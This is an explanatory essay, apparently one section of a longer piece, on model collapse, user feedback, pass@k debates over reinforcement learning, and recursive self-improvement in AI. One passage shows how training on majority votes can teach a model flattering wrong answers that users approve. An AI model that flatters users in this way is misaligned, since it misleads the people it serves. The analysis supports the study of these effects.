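A style used in 30 of the 100 letters would almost never disappear in a single generation, so rare styles tend to be lost first. Average quality might hardly change, since only one of the original 100 letters used humour. But the loss would matter to the woman if a joke was the only thing that would make her brother keep reading.

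Collapse can also speed up, because each generation inherits the errors of the one before. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) calculates this for data that follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Measure the distance from the original data on a scale from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap. After T generations of training only on generated data, the average distance is at least

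1 − exp(−T² d / (128πn))

where d is the effective number of dimensions and n is the size of the smallest sample. If d and n are equal, this lower limit is 0.22 after 10 generations and 0.63 after 20. Language is not Gaussian, so the formula does not predict how fast a chat assistant would deteriorate.

### Keeping the human data

The best-supported remedy is to keep the human data and add generated data to it. In the example, a developer could keep the original 100 letters and add 100 new ones in each generation. The humorous letter would stay in the training data, although its share could still shrink.

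Random errors also accumulate much more slowly. Let p be the original share of humorous letters, n the number written in each generation, and v = p(1 − p)/n the variance that one new batch introduces. If each batch replaces the last, the variance after T generations is close to Tv as long as T is much smaller than n. If the batches accumulate, each new one is a smaller part of the total, and the variance is at most

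v (1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/(T + 1)²)

After ten generations, this is 0.56v, compared with nearly 10v under replacement, and it never exceeds 0.65v. This calculation assumes the model learns the shares perfectly. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) cites a similar, more general result from 2024 that keeping real data alongside accumulated generated data can keep a model's test error bounded.

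It is still unclear how much human data is enough. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on generated data, and warns that even a small proportion of it can cause collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving further. *The Deterministic Horizon*, however, argues that even 1% real data makes a difference. These results may be compatible, because a model whose error stays bounded does not get steadily worse but may still fail to improve with more data.

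In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) derive a minimum rate at which human data must enter training. An earlier formula used ordinary geometric distance and could give a meaninglessly weak limit for data with very many dimensions. Marchi and colleagues use a distance measure designed for probabilities and conclude that the required ratio differs from the one the earlier work implied.

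A model can get worse at some skills even when its average error stays bounded. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* examined individual skills in a Llama model trained on accumulated generated data. Training tended to strengthen skills the model was already good at and weaken those it had barely learned. An assistant might therefore become more reliable at ordinary business letters and worse at unusual personal ones, with little change in its overall score.

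Much of the theory of model collapse assumes that generated data enters training unfiltered. Chen and colleagues link collapse to weak evaluation, and a verifier can prevent some of the damage by removing wrong outputs. But if the outputs are apology letters, a judge that scores conventional letters higher could eliminate the humorous one sooner than chance would.

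## Whether more users and more rounds keep adding gains

People write to a popular assistant every day, which gives it a steady supply of the human text that prevents model collapse. This suggests a loop in which a better model attracts more users, whose reactions improve it further.

But a loop can keep adding gains without compounding. Suppose the first round of training improves a model by 10 points and each later round adds r times as much as the one before. If r is less than 1, the total approaches

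10 / (1 − r)

Suppose a model gains 10 points in its first round of training, and each later round adds r times as much as the one before. If r is 0.5, the model never gains more than 20 points in total. The gains compound only if r is greater than 1. More users might raise r by supplying better data, and more rounds might raise it if each gave the model abilities that helped it learn in the next.

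### How many ratings a small improvement takes

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version raises users' approval from 50% to 52%. It shows the old and new versions to different users, and the number of ratings it needs for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the versions are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With rates of 0.50 and 0.52, n is about 9,800, or roughly 10,000 ratings per version.

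If an assistant has 10 million conversations a day and users rate 1% of them, it collects enough ratings for both versions in under five hours. At the same rate, an assistant with 10,000 conversations a day would need more than six months. Changes of 2% to 3%, like those Cursor reported for Composer's edits and user complaints, are therefore much easier to measure in a widely used product.

However, each additional user helps less than the last. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many ratings, so having 100 times as many users makes the smallest detectable difference only ten times smaller. The formula also assumes that ratings are independent. If each user gives ten ratings and any two from the same user have a correlation of 0.2, the developer needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many ratings, or about 27,000 per version.

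Testing many versions also produces false positives. If a company released 144 checkpoints in a month and none was better than the last, about 2.5% of them, or three or four, would still look significantly better by chance. Adding users doesn't reduce this number, because the developer has fixed the test's false-positive rate at 5%, split equally between apparent improvements and apparent declines.

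### When most users prefer the wrong answer

Suppose 60% of users prefer a flattering wrong answer to a correct one, and the developer trains on whichever wins the vote.

| Votes | Chance that the correct answer wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 11 | 25% |
| 101 | 2% |
| 1,001 | less than one in a billion |

If 60% of users preferred the correct answer, enough votes would make that answer almost certain to win. More votes identify the majority's preference more reliably, even when the majority is wrong.

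The same thing happens when a developer averages ratings to estimate how good an answer is. If b is the bias that users share and σ is the standard deviation of individual ratings, the typical error of the average over n ratings is

√(b² + σ²/n)

For yes-or-no ratings near 50%, σ is about 0.5. If flattery inflates approval by 10 points, b is 0.1, and beyond 25 ratings the bias is the larger source of error. With a million ratings, the error is still 10 points. If unbiased experts checked a random sample of 400 answers, the typical error would be only 2.5 points, so a small, carefully checked sample can be more accurate than a very large number of user ratings.

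Feedback can also accurately reflect what most users want without representing everyone. Among the WildChat users whom Jin and colleagues examined, 59.8% preferred expert-level answers, while 24.1% wanted answers that beginners could understand. Users also disagreed about length, and some preferred step-by-step reasoning in mathematics but quick takeaways in everyday advice.

Having more users helps if the developer studies these groups separately. Comparing two versions for five groups of users and 20 kinds of request requires 100 tests, which together need about two million ratings. The assistant with 10 million conversations a day could collect these in about 20 days, but a small company realistically could not.

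### Rare requests and expert work

More users also bring more kinds of request. Jin and colleagues converted 500 requests from each of three collections into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The average distance between requests was 0.865 for the real user requests in WildChat, and 0.848 and 0.751 for two training collections made with paid annotators. Real requests are therefore at least as varied as curated ones, although a sample of 500 gives little indication of how often the same request recurs among millions.

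New users contribute mostly by adding rare cases. A kind of request that makes up 1% of the total appears about 10,000 times in the first million requests, and the next 10,000 examples probably add little. A kind that makes up one in a million has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first million, but will almost certainly appear in the first ten million. Ten million requests would contain about ten examples of it, which can be enough to reveal that the assistant fails at it but are far too few to measure a small improvement.

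The limits of users' knowledge are harder to overcome. A user writing to her brother can tell whether a letter sounds like her, but she may be unable to check a proof or a contract. Suppose that out of every 100 answers, ten contain an obvious error and ten contain an error that usually takes an expert to notice. If users catch 80% of the obvious errors and 10% of the others, they complain about nine answers, eight of which have obvious errors.

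Training then removes all the obvious errors. Complaints fall from nine to one, but ten answers are still wrong, and users approve nine of them. Ten times as many users would produce ten times as many complaints about the errors that only experts notice, but also ten times as many approvals of them. Users' reactions become less informative as the remaining mistakes become harder to spot, unless the developer can identify which users are qualified to judge.

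### New abilities or more reliable old ones

More rounds of reinforcement learning would be most valuable if they gave a model new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) argued that current methods mostly make existing abilities more reliable. The same sharpening occurs when a model grades its own answers, but the methods in the paper take their reward from a reliable check.

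The dispute turns on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%. Pass@1 measures what a user gets from one answer, while pass@256 roughly measures what the model can do at all. Training can raise one while lowering the other, as in this invented example with two problems.

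| | Success per attempt on problem A | Success per attempt on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who asks once, but it has lost the ability to solve problem B.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when each model had a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose to the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

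Lucky guesses could explain part of this, because a model may reach the right number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the 25 hardest school-level problems that the base model had solved, and for 24 of them, at least one solution was properly reasoned. Results were similar in coding, where guessing is nearly impossible because a program has to pass every test.

Training on solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, did extend what a model could solve. The trained model beat its base model at every number of attempts (k) tested. The solutions contained reasoning that the model rarely or never produced itself, so it could not have learned it by practising on its own successes.

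In most newer experiments, standard training adds few abilities, although the counting methods differ. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that standard training made 5.4% of problems newly solvable and another 6.3% no longer solvable. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts may fail in the next 256.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models they had started from and found another reason why scores rise. Every test limits how many tokens a model may write, and an answer that exceeds the limit counts as wrong. Suppose a base model finishes 60% of its answers in time and 70% of those are correct, while the trained model finishes 90% and gets 75% of those right. The score rises from 42% to 67.5%, a gain of 25.5 points:

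- finishing: (0.90 − 0.60) × 0.75 = 22.5 points
- reliability: 0.60 × (0.75 − 0.70) = 3 points

Yang calls the third part reach. It is the trained model's score on problems that the base model finished eight times and always got wrong, minus the base model's score on problems that the trained model finished eight times and always got wrong. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. With tight token limits, about 82% of the change came from finishing within the limit. On problems where training had helped under a limit of 4,000 tokens, the base model scored 44% and the trained model 68%. The base model scored 80% on the same problems when it could write 64,000 tokens.

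Where the base model already had enough room, most of the gain was in reliability. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and 3.5% of these successes held up when he sampled more answers or read the solutions. This is strong evidence about these 20 models, but it comes from one author, and eight failed attempts don't prove that a model can never solve a problem. All 20 started from models that already reasoned at length, so they may have had less to learn.

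Losing rare solutions matters more in a loop than in a single training run. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) cites work by Kang and colleagues in which checkpoints with higher accuracy before reinforcement learning sometimes performed worse after it. Success over many attempts predicted the final result better than initial accuracy did. A developer who always keeps the checkpoint with the highest pass@1 may therefore choose a poor starting point for the next round.

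### How old skills combine into new ones

The case that training can create new abilities rests mainly on tasks with many steps. If a solution has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the solution about once in 70,000 attempts. Its pass@256 is less than 0.4%, so by Yue and colleagues' measure it practically can't solve the problem. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model completes the solution 7.7% of the time, and its pass@256 is almost 100%.

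*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training a model on sub-tasks it can already solve builds reasoning paths that were absent before. On this view, the complete solution is new for any practical purpose, even though the model could already do every step. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what counts as an ability.

Qu also describes a more direct test of this by Yuan and colleagues. They taught models individual functions, such as f and g, but withheld the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, a skill they could also use in new settings.

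Knowing the parts is not always enough. In Qu's own tests with three small language models, some checkpoints could carry out every step reliably but still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution that training could reward. A modest number of worked examples of the combination fixed this. Qu distinguishes three situations:

- **The model sometimes produces full solutions.** Reinforcement learning makes them more frequent.
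- **It has the necessary skills but almost never combines them.** It may need easier combinations first, or rewards for partial progress.
- **It lacks some of the skills.** It needs other training before reinforcement learning can help much.

If a model solves a problem in 0.1% of its attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts contain a success to learn from. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to make such problems usable. They gave a model 256 attempts at each problem to find the limit of its ability. They selected ten problems that had taken it slightly more than 32 attempts and ten just beyond the 256-attempt limit. The model learned from a teacher's solutions to these 20 problems before reinforcement learning resumed. They ran this procedure three times.

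Across five models, the method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This shows that repeated rounds can extend the range of problems a model solves. But the method relied on a teacher in every round, so the results are better evidence that small amounts of outside help work than that a model can improve alone.

Some researchers also report that much longer training extends the range of solvable problems without a teacher. Yang's comparison included ProRL v2, a model from this line of work, and on physics its entire gain at its training limit came from finishing in time. This doesn't settle whether longer training extends the range of solvable problems closer to those the model was trained on. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that the outcome depends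 on the base model, and that new behaviour is most likely near the edge of what it can already do. Theoretical work by Foster and colleagues, summarised in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), similarly showed that reinforcement learning often can't succeed unless the base model already gives good answers with reasonable probability.

### Learning from consequences

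David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, make a more ambitious proposal in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), calling for AI systems that keep learning from their own interactions with the world. Jin and colleagues take up the proposal, arguing that high-quality human data is running out and that a system can't get beyond existing human knowledge by imitation alone. They consider conversations with users an essential part of the experience these systems should learn from.

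The best argument for this view is that real-world outcomes can provide information that neither the model nor its users had. If the assistant learned that the woman's brother replied to one letter and ignored another, it would have information it could not get by rereading the drafts. If many users chose to report such outcomes, it might find approaches that both people and models underrate, just as TD-Gammon led experts to abandon a favourite opening.

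The pass@k results don't refute this. Yue and colleagues tested models that answered fixed questions in a single turn. They suggest the limits they found may come from poor exploration or from the lack of extended interaction with an environment, and they leave open whether much more training could overcome those limits.

Sceptics argue that a loop with no outside check will stop producing gains, as self-grading and self-set problems did in experiments. Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed external standard, from open-ended self-improvement, in which the system also changes the standard. Nearly all of the papers they surveyed study the bounded kind. The survey covers only what the leading AI companies publish, so we can't tell from it what is possible inside them.

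In Silver and Sutton's proposal, the check comes from the world, so the loop isn't closed in this sense. It is harder to know how much reliable feedback the world will provide, and how soon. The brother's reply, for example, may come late and depend on many things besides the letter. An outside check also doesn't guarantee unlimited progress. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, the curve for theorem proving flattened even though Lean checked every proof.

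### When AI systems do AI research

A model can also help build its successors by writing training code, designing experiments or finding better algorithms. Learning from users or self-play changes the model's weights but normally leaves the training method the same. A better training method can make all later learning more efficient, so gains from this kind of work have a clearer way to compound.

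Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this route. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. In their model it does so when

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

Each term is an elasticity or a close equivalent, so it compares proportional changes. The first is the growth in algorithmic efficiency relative to the growth in research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the estimate is 1. The third is about 6.5 when capability is measured by the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The second therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index would have to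 make AI research at least 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, a fourfold gain is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or an increase of about 9%. A rate of 15% per point would have required productivity to rise about ninefold.

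The shortfall may be larger than it looks, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. A separate survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only about 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. But the effect seems to be growing as models take over more kinds of research work.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, rather than three times. If that is right and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7%, below the 9% estimate. But research effort may also be growing faster than their older data show, which would raise the threshold again. Two of the paper's authors work at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. In a note on an earlier version of the paper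 (METR, 2026), they call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

Even if AI progress began to accelerate and sustain itself, the gains might be narrow. Models would have to get better at improving algorithms, where results are often easy to check, but they wouldn't have to get better at work such as advising a family. Shortages of computing power, human judgement or good data could also slow the acceleration.

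Cunningham and colleagues' extended model includes a loop much closer to the one that begins with users. Better models bring in more business, which produces more data, which improves the models. For this loop to sustain itself without help from the others, the model requires

(effect of capability on business) × (effect of data on capability) > 1

if data grows in proportion to business. Suppose a 10% rise in capability brings 10% more business and data, and 10% more data raises capability by 1%. The product is 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, so each improvement leads to another only a tenth as large. Shared biases and errors that users can't detect would reduce the second number, while feedback from real outcomes could increase it. Cunningham and colleagues list both effects among the quantities that researchers still need to estimate.
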